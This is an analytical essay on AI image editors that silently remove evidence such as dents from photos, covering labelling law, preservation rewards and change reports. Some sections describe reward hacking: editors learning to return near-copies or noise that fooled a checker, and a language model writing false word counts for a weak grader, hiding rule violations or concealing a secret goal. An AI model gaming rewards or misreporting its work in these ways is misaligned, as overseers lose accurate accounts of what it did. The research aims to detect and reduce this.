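The deep-fake rule covers realistic pictures of objects and places as well as people, and applies even if nobody intended to deceive. One of the Commission's examples is an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is. By the same reasoning, an agent who publishes a listing photo after AI has removed a damp patch from it would probably have to label it. The rule doesn't cover lighting and cosmetic adjustments that hardly affect whether the picture seems authentic. As with California's listing law, an agent who hasn't noticed that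 the patch is missing won't know to label the photo.

The Commission says that Article 50 does not require providers to record a picture's full provenance chain, though they may use one to meet the marking duty. It encourages online platforms to preserve the marks but does not require them to.

### A label, a list of edits or the original

A label is the cheapest remedy, and a visible one can survive compression. But the same label would appear on harmless and harmful edits, so it becomes less informative as AI processing becomes more common. If 80% of an insurer's photos were AI-processed, and 1% of all its photos had lost a dent as a result, a labeled photo would have a 1.25% chance of missing a dent, compared with 1% for a photo picked at random.

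A list of edits works well for crops and exposure settings, which an examiner can repeat. With a generative edit, the insurer can learn from the list which tool the driver used and perhaps which area the request covered. The insurer can learn about the missing dent from the list only if the editor records its own changes accurately.

With the original, the insurer can find the dent without relying on the editor's account. C2PA lets a file carry an "original preservation image", which checking software verifies using a separate hash. Including the original makes the file larger and can expose things the user had good reason to hide, such as a child's face they blurred or cropped out. Someone also has to compare the two versions, and the original may contain the camera's own errors.

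These remedies work best together. An insurer can use the label to identify which photos to check, the list to see where to start, and the signed hash to confirm that the original is the right one. California requires a disclosure and access to the original, as Online Marketplaces notes, while Article 50 requires only marks and labels.

Insurers can avoid much of this by asking for the file as the camera saved it. If the photo was taken in a dark garage, the insurer can brighten its own copy with an ordinary exposure slider.

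## Methods that keep the rest of the picture unchanged

Many people will keep using generative editors even when an exposure slider would do. Two approaches could make those editors safer. The first is to repair the output by combining it with the original, which works with any commercial editor because it needs only the two pictures. The second is to train the model to change less of the picture, which requires access to the model.

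### Merging the AI picture with the original

Zhao and Brown designed their structural refinement method for requests that a masked composite can't help with, such as brightening a whole photo. In three steps, it takes colour and brightness from the AI picture and structure from the camera picture.

An **alignment** program estimates how far each part of the AI-edited picture has shifted and moves it back. It may bend the picture freely, unlike the alignment used in a check, because its purpose is to undo changes to outlines.

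**Colour matching** adjusts the camera picture to match the AI picture's colours. The program applies a contrast curve, a colour table and a brightness correction only to the whole picture, because a local adjustment could copy the pale patch of an invented cloud into a clear sky. In the garage photo, colour matching would raise the brightness of the metal from 110 to about 150 and that of the dent from 90 to about 130.

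**Fusion.** A neural network separates the content that both pictures share from the content found in only one of them. If u is what only the camera picture contains and v is what only the AI picture contains, then roughly

camera picture = shared + u

AI picture = shared + v

merged picture = shared + u

The network discards v. In the garage example, the shared content is a smooth door at 150 and u is a dent 20 levels darker, so the merged picture shows the dent at 130.

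No correct merged pictures exist to train on, so Zhao and Brown made artificial training examples from clean photos. A noisier version of each photo stood in for the camera picture. To imitate the AI picture, they shifted the clean photo, pasted pieces of it in the wrong places and had a diffusion model redraw its texture. The network learned to recover the clean photo from these two versions.

The test used pictures edited by Nano Banana Pro. The table compares the method with Neural Preset, an existing program that recolours each pixel by a rule that doesn't depend on the surrounding pixels. Edge similarity measures how closely the outlines match those in the camera picture (1 is identical), and colour distance measures how far the colours are from those in the AI picture (0 is identical).

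| | Tone: edge similarity | Tone: colour distance | Dark scenes: edge similarity | Dark scenes: colour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | 1 | 0.205 | 1 | 0.336 |
| AI picture | 0.503 | 0 | 0.593 | 0 |
| Merged picture | 0.902 | 0.058 | 0.864 | 0.065 |
| Neural Preset | 0.992 | 0.094 | 0.988 | 0.179 |

Merging restored most of the lost structure while keeping most of the new look. Zhao and Brown chose the scenes for the 285 tone pictures because the AI output was visibly wrong, so the AI picture's low score there is not typical of all edits. But without retraining, the method also raised edge similarity from 0.461 to 0.906 on 493 largely unselected scenes edited with OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5.

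Neural Preset may be the better choice for evidence such as a photograph of a dent in an insurance claim, where showing the damage accurately matters more than attractive colours. It matched the AI picture's colours less closely, especially in dark scenes, but it kept nearly all the edges and cannot draw new ones.

The merged picture can still contain errors. A final network improves fine detail by adding a correction to the aligned AI picture, so invented detail remains wherever the correction is inadequate. The method also removes noise, and may remove a faint scratch that looks like noise. Zhao and Brown acknowledge that the method reduces invented detail but doesn't eliminate it.

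Zhao and Brown exclude enlargement and deblurring, and the method is also unsuitable for adding or removing objects. If an officer asked for a badge to be added to a photo, the network would probably discard it because it appears only in the AI picture. A masked composite suits that request better.

### What the hallucination map shows

The fusion step also produces a map of what the editor may have invented. For each pixel, the program measures the strength of v and divides it by the highest value in the picture, giving a number from 0 to 1. An invented cloud should stand out clearly on the map.

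An erased dent may not appear on the map, because the map shows v and the dent, which only the camera picture contains, belongs to u. The merged picture could therefore regain the dent while the map stayed blank at that spot. An examiner looking for erasures would also need a map of u.

Another problem with dividing by the highest value is that the strongest point always scores 1, however slight the change. Zhao and Brown compare prompts by averaging the map over the whole picture, which measures how widespread the changes are rather than how serious. An editor that invented one object covering 1% of the picture and changed nothing else would average about 0.01, while one that made the same faint change everywhere would average 1.

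Subject to that caution, their prompt test is useful. They edited 20 scenes twice with each of five prompts. A request to make the picture more vivid and pleasing averaged 0.083. Adding a strict ban on new objects, textures and changes of shape reduced this to 0.054. A request that named only colour, contrast and tonal balance averaged 0.045 without a ban. The test was small and has no error bars, but it suggests that the driver should ask for more brightness rather than a better photo.

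### Protecting the source during the edit

A program can also protect the source during editing. *SR-Edit*, by Wang et al., makes a quick preliminary edit and subtracts the source from it. It treats large, connected differences as the requested change and small, scattered ones as accidents. It then continues the edit while keeping the rest of the picture matched to the source, and repeatedly updates its estimate of which area should change.

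This should reduce slight colour drift. But like other masks estimated by subtraction, it would probably treat a missing dent or a newly clean wall as part of the requested edit. *Overpainting* (2026) describes how simple subtraction can also miss new content that closely matches the old colour but has a different texture.

### Training pairs that keep the damage

Developers could also train an editor to brighten a photograph without repairing the damage it shows. They would need before-and-after pairs in which the damage is visible in both pictures. These pairs are easy to make, because changing the exposure of any photo of a dented door produces a correct "after" picture. Applying ten exposure settings to the 2,241 dent photographs mentioned earlier would give 22,410 pairs, although the developer would then need other photographs for testing.

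Training a model to make local edits requires pairs of images that differ only in the requested area. *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* (2026) makes some of its pairs by exact operations on image layers, which determine which pixels change. A developer could use the same technique to add badges, arrows or captions to photos of damaged objects.

Another useful kind of training pair uses the same picture as input and output. The request might be to return an exact copy, or to remove an object that isn't there. These pairs teach the model that it should sometimes change nothing. Too many could teach it to ignore requests, and training on them can't recover detail that the encoder has already lost.

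Existing collections also need stricter filters, because pairs with small unrequested changes can currently pass. For *Janus-Pro-R1* (2025), researchers asked a vision-language model two yes-or-no questions about each pair, including whether the edit followed the instruction. In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that such models are better at describing differences than at grading edits directly. In their method, a model lists the obvious and subtle differences between the two pictures, then a second step uses that list to score, from 1 to 5, how well the edit followed the request and how well it preserved everything else.

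They used this method to build 370,000 examples for training a reward model, but the method could also be used to reject faulty pairs. Their source data contained few bad edits, so they rewrote some requests so that the pictures no longer matched them. These mismatches are easy to see and probably do little to teach a model to notice a missing scratch.

With an accurate mask of the requested change, a developer could filter image pairs more strictly, rejecting those that differ outside the mask or repairing them by copying back the original pixels. *Overpainting* trains a network to find this mask from the original and edited pictures. Each training example is made by pasting an object from one photo onto another, then adding noise and brightness shifts to imitate an editor's drift. But the paper compares its masks with hand-drawn ones on only ten edited pictures, and a network trained to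 ignore drift may also ignore a stain that the editor has faded.

### A penalty for changes outside the mask

During training, a loss function measures the model's error, and the program adjusts the model to reduce it. A developer can add a penalty for unrequested change:

L = L_edit + λ · ‖(1 − M)(y − x)‖²

L_edit is the usual loss for learning the edit. The second term sums the squared changes outside the mask M, weighted by λ.

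Consider one pixel outside the mask, and suppose L_edit is also a squared error. If the pixel has value x in the source and t in the training target, the output that minimises the loss is

y = (t + λx) / (1 + λ)

Suppose an editor is asked to add a vase to an image of a room, and the result is used as a training pair. In the target image, the editor has also removed a stain from the wall, and the vase casts a shadow just outside the mask.

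| λ | Stain (source 150, target 200) | Shadow (source 200, target 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 160 |
| 1 | 175 | 180 |
| 9 | 155 | 196 |

With λ at 0, the model learns to clean the wall. At λ = 9, it keeps most of the stain, but the vase hardly casts a shadow. If λ is very large and the mask misses part of the requested change, the model learns to return a near copy of the input.

A perfect mask would avoid that conflict, but *Rethinking Scribble-Guided Image Editing* notes that edits to real photographs often change nearby shadows and lighting, so the edited area has no exact boundary. The paper therefore uses masks in the loss only for its artificial pairs.

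The penalty doesn't protect the driver's photo, because M marks the whole picture as editable, which makes the second term always zero. Marking nothing as editable would penalise the brightening. A developer could instead compare y with a copy of x brightened by a simple curve, much as Zhao and Brown do in their colour-matching step.

Some developers weight the loss the other way, toward the edited area. *DreamLite* (2026) multiplies the loss there by

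w = log₂(A_total / A_edit) + 1

where A_total is the area of the picture and A_edit the area of the edit. An edit covering 1/64 of the picture has a weight of 7, which raises its share of the total weight from 1.6% to 10%. The rest of the picture still has 90%, so the model has plenty of reason to copy it.

The extra weight is meant to help with small edits, which models do badly. GPT-Image-2 scored 1.7% on the smallest edits in *PaintBench* and 24.1% on the largest. However, Xu and colleagues link the low scores on small edits to changes elsewhere in the picture, which extra weight on the edited area does not discourage.

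*CoCoEdit* (2026) uses a loss that is closer to the penalty above. One term pulls the area outside the mask toward the source image, and another pushes the edited area away from it, which should discourage near-copies.

### Separate rewards for the edit and the rest of the picture

In reinforcement learning, the model produces several versions of each edit, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring versions more likely. *From Plans to Pixels* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and Lee, 2026) uses a single score for following the instruction, preserving identity and looking good, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. However, its system can choose a tool that edits only a selected region, which helps preserve the rest of the picture.

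*Edit-GRPO* (2026) uses two separate rewards. One measures how well the edit follows the request, and the other compares pixels, structure and general appearance outside the edited region.

Separate scores still have to be combined, and Zhao and colleagues showed how badly this can go. They first gave equal weight to execution E, meaning how well the edit followed the request, and consistency C, meaning how well it preserved the rest:

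R = 0.5E + 0.5C

An unchanged copy has E = 0 and C = 1, so it earns 0.5. A mediocre edit with E = 0.4 and C = 0.5 earns only 0.45. Copying is also much easier than editing, and the model learned to return nearly unchanged pictures. Their solution was to multiply:

R = E · (0.6 + 0.4C)

The copy now gets 0, and the mediocre edit gets 0.32. The researchers trained Qwen-Image-Edit with each formula and tested it on GEdit-Bench, which scores edits out of 10.

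| Reward | Following instructions | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| E · (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

Picture quality was highest when the model had almost stopped editing, presumably because it was returning good source pictures.

The multiplied reward gives too little weight to preservation for use with evidence, though. An edit that carries out the request perfectly but ruins everything else scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for one that does half the job and preserves the rest perfectly. A claimant can try again if the photo is still too dark, but if the edit removes a dent, they may never find out why the insurer refused to pay.

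### Reward models that look for small changes

The usefulness of a preservation reward depends on how accurately the reward model scores preservation. The reward model trained by Zhao and colleagues differed from human scores by an average of 0.73 points out of 5 on preservation, compared with 0.53 on following the request.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreserveReward*, trained a reward model for preservation alone. During training, the model is given the whole pictures from before and after the edit, and it learns from two versions of itself that use matching close-ups of both pictures to reveal small changes. One version uses only the close-ups, while the other also uses the whole pictures, so it can determine whether a change belongs to the request. Once trained, the model needs only the whole pictures.

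The close-ups helped. In one benchmark, people chose which of two edits better preserved the source. The smaller version of the model matched their choices 67.3% of the time when trained on scores alone and 80.6% with the full method. The larger version reached 84.7%, slightly ahead of the best general model tested, GPT-6.1-Sol, at 82.7%.

Li and colleagues then used several reward models to train the editor Qwen-Image-2.1. The table shows how well each reward model agreed with people and how well the resulting editor avoided unrequested changes. Higher is better in every column.

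| Reward model | Agreement with people | GEditBench v2 (out of 10) | KRIS-Bench (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| FIRM-8B (Zhao and colleagues) | 53.7% | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| RationalRewards-8B | 65.4% | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-9B | 59.0% | 8.21 | 3.85 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 8.94 | 3.86 |
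| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 9.02 | 4.07 |

On GEditBench v2, training with four of the five competing reward models made the editor worse at preservation. Reinforcement learning with a poor reward model can therefore increase unrequested changes. The best result was an improvement of 0.19 points, about a sixth of the distance to a perfect score.

These figures have an important gap because Li and colleagues trained the editor on preservation scores but report no measure of whether it still carried out the requests. An editor that returned every picture unchanged would do extremely well in the last two columns. Li and colleagues show selected examples of successful edits, but these are not enough to rule out a collapse like the one Zhao and colleagues observed.

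Other rewards take less computation but would probably miss small damage. *ProductConsistency* (2026) has a model caption the product before and after the edit, then rewards similar captions and accurate text. The text check could protect a serial number, but if neither caption mentions a scratch, erasing it does not lower the reward. Training also runs at 512 by 512 pixels, where a fine scratch may not be visible.

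*UniRL-Zero* (2025) has the editor reverse its own edit and compares the result with the source. If brightening removed a dent, darkening the picture again would not bring it back, so in principle this test could catch the loss. But it compares the pictures with CLIP, a model that matches pictures by their general content, so it would probably miss a dent that had disappeared from a car door.

*Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) reports competitive results in preserving the rest of the picture without a reward made for editing. It uses rewards designed for generating new pictures, which compare a picture with a description of what it should show. For a photograph used as evidence, that description would have to mention every mark that mattered.

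### A rubric that asks for scratches

Written criteria let people inspect what a reward model rewards. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, a vision-language model explained why one picture was preferred in each of about 100 pairs, then turned the explanations into a rubric. A judge used the rubric to compare two edits at a time during training.

Under the heading of material integrity, the rubric for editing includes a tip for the judge to "introduce or maintain natural imperfections" such as scratches, dust and wear where appropriate. Only maintaining them is faithful, because an introduced scratch shows damage that never happened. An editor that has learned that wear looks more realistic could add it to a photograph of a car door, and the claimant could then be accused of fraud.

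The error is easy to miss because the tip opposes beautification. It probably comes from judging new pictures, where a few scratches make a surface more convincing and there is no original to check them against. The project's rubric for generated pictures has a similar tip. Another editing tip asks for "clean, polished outputs", which could instead favour erasing real wear.

The project's automatic check would not catch either problem. It tests whether a rubric leads the judge to choose the picture people preferred, and people may well prefer a realistic scratch that was never there. The judge's instructions describe the original as the ground truth, which should help, and the published results don't show that the trained editor added scratches. But the judge must always choose a winner, so if both edits have erased the dent, one of them still earns the full reward.

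A better tip would tell the judge that an edit should keep every mark visible in the original and add none, unless the request says otherwise. The judge would also need the option to reject both edits.

### Whether preservation weakens the edit

Penalties and rewards for preservation can make an editor change too little, as the near-copies show. But Zhao and colleagues found that their editor followed instructions slightly better after training with the multiplied reward than before. They give no separate preservation score for the trained editor, and Li and colleagues give no score for following requests, so neither study can show the trade-off between preserving the picture and following instructions.

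Comparisons of different editors give mixed results. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, people rated 500 edited portraits from 1 to 5 on how well the edit succeeded and how much the person's apparent race had changed.

| Editor | Edit success (higher is better) | Race change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 4.12 | 1.45 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.86 | 1.52 |
| Step1X-Edit | 2.97 | 1.39 |

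Step1X-Edit changed people the least but was by far the worst at carrying out requests. Qwen-Image-Edit did better than FLUX.2-dev on both measures, so an editor can get better at carrying out requests without changing people more. A trade-off between the two may still appear once an editor is as good as its design allows.

None of these methods appears to have been tested on damage that someone would use as evidence. Their benchmarks cover changes such as new colours, added objects and edited text, and most average over the whole picture or use a general score from a model. Researchers could fill this gap by running the dent test proposed earlier on the same editor before and after preservation training. They would need to measure both how many dents survived and how much brighter the photos became, because an editor that returned every photo unchanged would keep all the dents.

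## Training an editor to report what it changed

Even an editor trained to preserve damage will sometimes remove it, and the driver in the garage would want to know when it had. Developers could train editors to return a report of what they changed with every picture. No one appears to have published a study of doing this for an editor's users, but researchers have built and tested several parts of such a system.

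### What a good report contains

A good change report names each fact that the edit altered, where it is in the picture, and whether the user asked for the change. For the brightened garage photo, it might look like this:

| Change | Place | Requested? |
|---|---|---|
| Picture is brighter | Whole picture | Yes |
| Dent no longer visible | Driver's door, below the handle | No |
| Lettering on a sticker is now unreadable | Rear window, lower left | No |

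The report has to list facts because a list of changed pixels would cover the whole picture. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) compared pictures before and after 2,400 edits by four editors, including FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen Image Edit. It divided each picture into 32-by-32-pixel squares, and in each editor's median edit, every square contained changed pixels.

*TECCI* (2026), a benchmark for difficult edits, uses a similar format for grading. The grader lists the changes the user requested, records whether the editor made each one, then lists any other changes it made. A change report should also include any requested changes that the editor failed to make.

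### Why an editor does not know what it changed

Some editors finish writing text before they make the picture. Sundara Rajan and colleagues describe an older editor, MGIE, in which a language model rewrites the user's request and a diffusion model then makes the picture. If a developer asked that language model for a report, it could only restate the plan. In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a training method for image generators, one model criticises a picture and another uses that criticism to write a better prompt without receiving the picture.

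A report produced this way could be fluent and still only repeat the request, for example, "The photo is brighter and everything else is unchanged." Nano Banana Pro's summaries repeatedly listed eight apples when the picture showed seven, possibly for a similar reason.

Simply asking for a more structured report may not help. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a language model that filled in a record about its work in the same output as its answer. Nobody had trained the model to fill in the record, and the record mirrored the answer. The study covers only one scenario, which did not involve images.

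To report accurately, a model has to compare the finished picture with the original.

### Editors that check their own output

Many newer systems examine the finished picture in order to improve it. *Inline Critic Steers Image Editing* (2026) describes several, including ReasonEdit, which plans an edit, makes it and reviews the result in a loop. The feedback typically comes from a separate vision-language model or reward model. *Rubric-CEPR* (2026) describes JarvisEvo, which trains one agent as both editor and evaluator. Sundara Rajan and colleagues make usually three or five versions of each step, and a trained verifier picks the highest-scoring one.

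These checks may not test for lost evidence. In *Unison* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret and generate pictures, the model edits a picture, judges whether the result satisfies the request, and writes an instruction for improving it. A brighter photo satisfies the driver's request even if the edit removed the dent.

*EditAgent* (2026) measures changes more directly, by calculating the share of pixels whose colour differs from the source by a ΔE of more than 8. In the garage photo, brightening would push both the dent and the surrounding metal past that threshold, so the share would be the same whether or not the dent survived. *EditAgent* also makes a map that is brighter where the difference is larger, and the missing dent would stand out on that map.

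According to *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), a critic that checks images poorly can miss real errors or trigger needless revisions of correct images. Each needless revision of a photo used as evidence risks removing a mark.

### A proposed training scheme

A developer could use these checks to train an editor to report its changes. The scheme proposed below has not been tested as a whole.

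1. The editor makes the requested edit.
2. Separate software compares the result with the original and lists the differences.
3. The model receives both pictures and the request, but not the software's list, and writes its report.
4. A grader matches the report's entries to the list and scores the report.

The software in step 2 should work without access to the request. Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025) built a system this way in *What Changed?* so that the intended edit would not bias the search. One model searches for objects that differ between two pictures, and another then checks whether each difference fits the request.

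The system was tested on 800 edited pictures. When people supplied the correct differences, the second model judged 85.4% of them correctly. Finding the differences was much harder. The first model scored 22.3 out of 100 on average precision, which measures how well it found the changed areas and drew boxes around them. It scored 40.1 when a box only had to overlap the correct one by half. These were small models from 2025, but the gap suggests that difficulty finding changes will limit a report more than difficulty judging what the user requested.

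Developers would have a more reliable list of changes if they made the changes themselves, for example with a program that erases a dent from a photo and records exactly where it was. Baraldi and colleagues made 97,000 training pairs by using older editing models to add, remove or alter objects. Their detector could pick up on faint traces left by those models, so they compressed the pictures to hide them. A developer who erased dents would need to do the same, or the model might learn to recognise traces of the erasing program instead of the missing dent.

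### How to score a report

Suppose an edit makes 10 factual changes, and the report lists 7 changes, of which 6 are real. Its recall, the share of real changes it includes, is 6/10, or 60%. Its precision, the share of its entries that are real, is 6/7, or about 86%. Someone who checked only the listed changes would find the report fairly accurate and miss the other 4.

Depending on how the report is scored, training can improve it or teach the editor to leave it empty. Each row of the table sets penalties for a real change that the editor reports, a real change that it omits, and a false entry. Training pushes the editor towards the report with the lowest total penalty.

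| Cost of an admitted / missed / false change | Report above | Empty report | Complete, correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 1 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 / 1 / 1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 / 3 / 1 | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| 0 / 3 / 1 | 13 | 30 | 0 |

In the first row, training penalizes the model only for the changes it lists, so it scores best by listing none. A developer could create this incentive by accident, for instance by counting the admitted changes to measure how careful the editor was. If reported and unreported changes carry the same penalty, an empty report scores as well as a perfect one and better than an honest attempt with a mistake in it. The penalty must therefore be larger for an unreported change than for a reported one.

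The same costs determine how sure the model should be before it lists a change. Let a, m and f be the costs of an admitted, missed and false change, and p the probability that a suspected change is real. Listing it costs pa + (1 − p)f on average, and leaving it out costs pm. If m is greater than a, listing is cheaper when

p > f / (f + m − a)

The threshold is 1/3 in the third row of the table and 1/4 in the last. A low threshold suits evidence because someone with the original can quickly dismiss a false alarm but may never discover an omission.

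The developer should still penalize the editor for unrequested changes, but through a reward separate from the one for the report, and based on the independent list. The penalty for erasing a dent is then the same whether or not the report mentions it. The developer should also avoid giving the editor points for each correct entry in the report, since the editor could then earn more by making more changes.

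Some changes also matter more than others. If the missing dent has weight 5 and each of the other nine changes has weight 1, the total is 14. A report that lists six changes but omits the dent has a weighted recall of 6/14, or 43%. If the dent is one of the six, its weighted recall is 10/14, or 71%.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that badly designed rewards make models write less. It trained a model to write long descriptions of single pictures. When a judge gave each description one overall score, false claims fell quickly, but the descriptions became much shorter and omitted more facts. Scoring individual claims produced a better balance.

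The same project penalised repeated use of phrases such as "possibly" and "A or B", which let a model avoid being wrong. An image editor could do the same in a change report by writing that "the door may look slightly different". Such wording is justified only when the pictures leave real doubt.

### The closest experiments with pictures

*Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the proposed scheme, although the researchers used lists of changes to train the editor and did not train it to write reports. For each request, FLUX.1 Kontext made a group of candidate edits. A vision-language model listed the requested changes each candidate had missed and the unrequested changes it had made. A language model merged the lists, and the vision-language model checked every candidate against the merged list. Candidates with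 fewer problems received higher rewards.

After training, the average pixel change outside the requested area was 8.4% lower on 600 test edits. Two people checked the lists for 60 groups of 16 candidates. They agreed that 553 of the 565 listed problems (98%) were visible, and found no evident omission in 58 groups. The older models that Yosef and colleagues tested did far worse, but the tests are not directly comparable. Pooling 16 candidates gives the model several chances to detect a type of problem, and a faint scratch might not count as an evident omission.

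Merging the lists mattered because the model often described one change in several ways or split it into several entries. On one benchmark, training on the raw counts gave an editing score of 3.28 out of 10, compared with 5.67 for the full method. A grader of change reports would also need to merge duplicates, because otherwise a model could look thorough by repeating itself.

In one failed variant, Chen and colleagues rewarded the editor only for avoiding unintended changes, and it learned to produce noise. The checking model listed almost no unintended changes, even though the original picture had disappeared. A simple pixel comparison would have caught this, so the independent list of changes should not depend on a language model alone.

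Other tests suggest that models often miss changes unless they are trained to spot them. In the multiple-choice test by Wan and colleagues, no model scored above 79.6% on questions about things that had appeared or disappeared. Four models did especially badly on changes in noise, texture, colour and lighting, wrongly answering "no difference" to between 48% and 81% of those questions.

Finding changes without a list of options is harder still. *DiffSpot* (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of web-page images. The best model found 40.7% of the true changes, and every model found less than 23% in the hardest group. Although the test did not use photographs, reporting the changes made to one requires the same kind of search.

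### Training language models to admit faults

The evidence on honesty training comes from language models and applies to image editors only by analogy. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer, then a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. This resembles the last row of the scoring table, where admitting a change carries no penalty.

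In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not report it in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader increasingly accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all the failures.

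Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that a grader can check one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. This part of the analogy fits pictures well, because a grader can check "the dent is missing from the driver's door" by looking at one spot but has to search the entire picture to check "nothing else changed".

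A model can also learn to admit faults more generally from simple examples. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it said truthfully whether its previous answer had been correct. When they later gave it a goal and told it to keep the goal secret, it usually admitted having one. It scored 0.98 for doing so, where 1 is perfect, up from 0 before training.

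The analogy is weakest where image editors have the most trouble, which is in noticing what they changed. GPT-4.1 had the secret goal in its written instructions and only had to reveal it, whereas an editor that removes a dent has no written record of it. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or had not realised it had made a mistake, which may be the usual situation for an image editor. Honesty training could make an editor more likely to report a change, but only if the editor notices it.

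Barak and colleagues suggest that a model may have an advantage in reporting on its own work because it can draw on the internal activity that produced the answer. They have not measured how much this helps. An editor whose text and pictures come from separate networks might not have this advantage.

### Objections to change reports

People may not read long reports. If an editor lists forty changes, mostly to gravel and reflections, a reader could miss a removed dent listed 31st. The report should start with unrequested changes to damage, text, faces and objects, and show enlarged crops from the original and edited pictures. An insurer's software could read the full list, but the ranking is important because a person may never see a change that the editor wrongly treats as trivial.

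The grader may also miss small changes, and training would then teach the model to leave them out of its report. Suppose an edit makes 10 changes but the grader lists only 8. A report of those 8 gets a perfect score, while a report of all 10 loses points for two supposedly false entries. Planted changes reduce this problem because the developer knows about them in advance. For other edits, a person or a close-up comparison should check disputed entries before the model loses points for them.

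An empty report would therefore never prove that nothing was lost. Suppose brightening removes a dent from 100 of 10,000 claim photos, and the reports mention 80 of these losses. The other 20 photos would reach the insurer with reports that don't mention the dent, and a claims handler might trust them more than photos with no report.

Even a complete report does not restore the evidence. An insurer who reads that a door had a dent still cannot tell how deep the dent was. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it, and Li and colleagues found that their model carried out its secret goals about as often after training as before.

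The report is most useful when the photo is edited, because the driver probably still has the original on the phone and can send that instead. If the editor also stores the report in a signed record, the insurer can see that the editor removed a dent and ask for the original. An insurer that already has both pictures should compare them itself and use the report as a guide to where to look.
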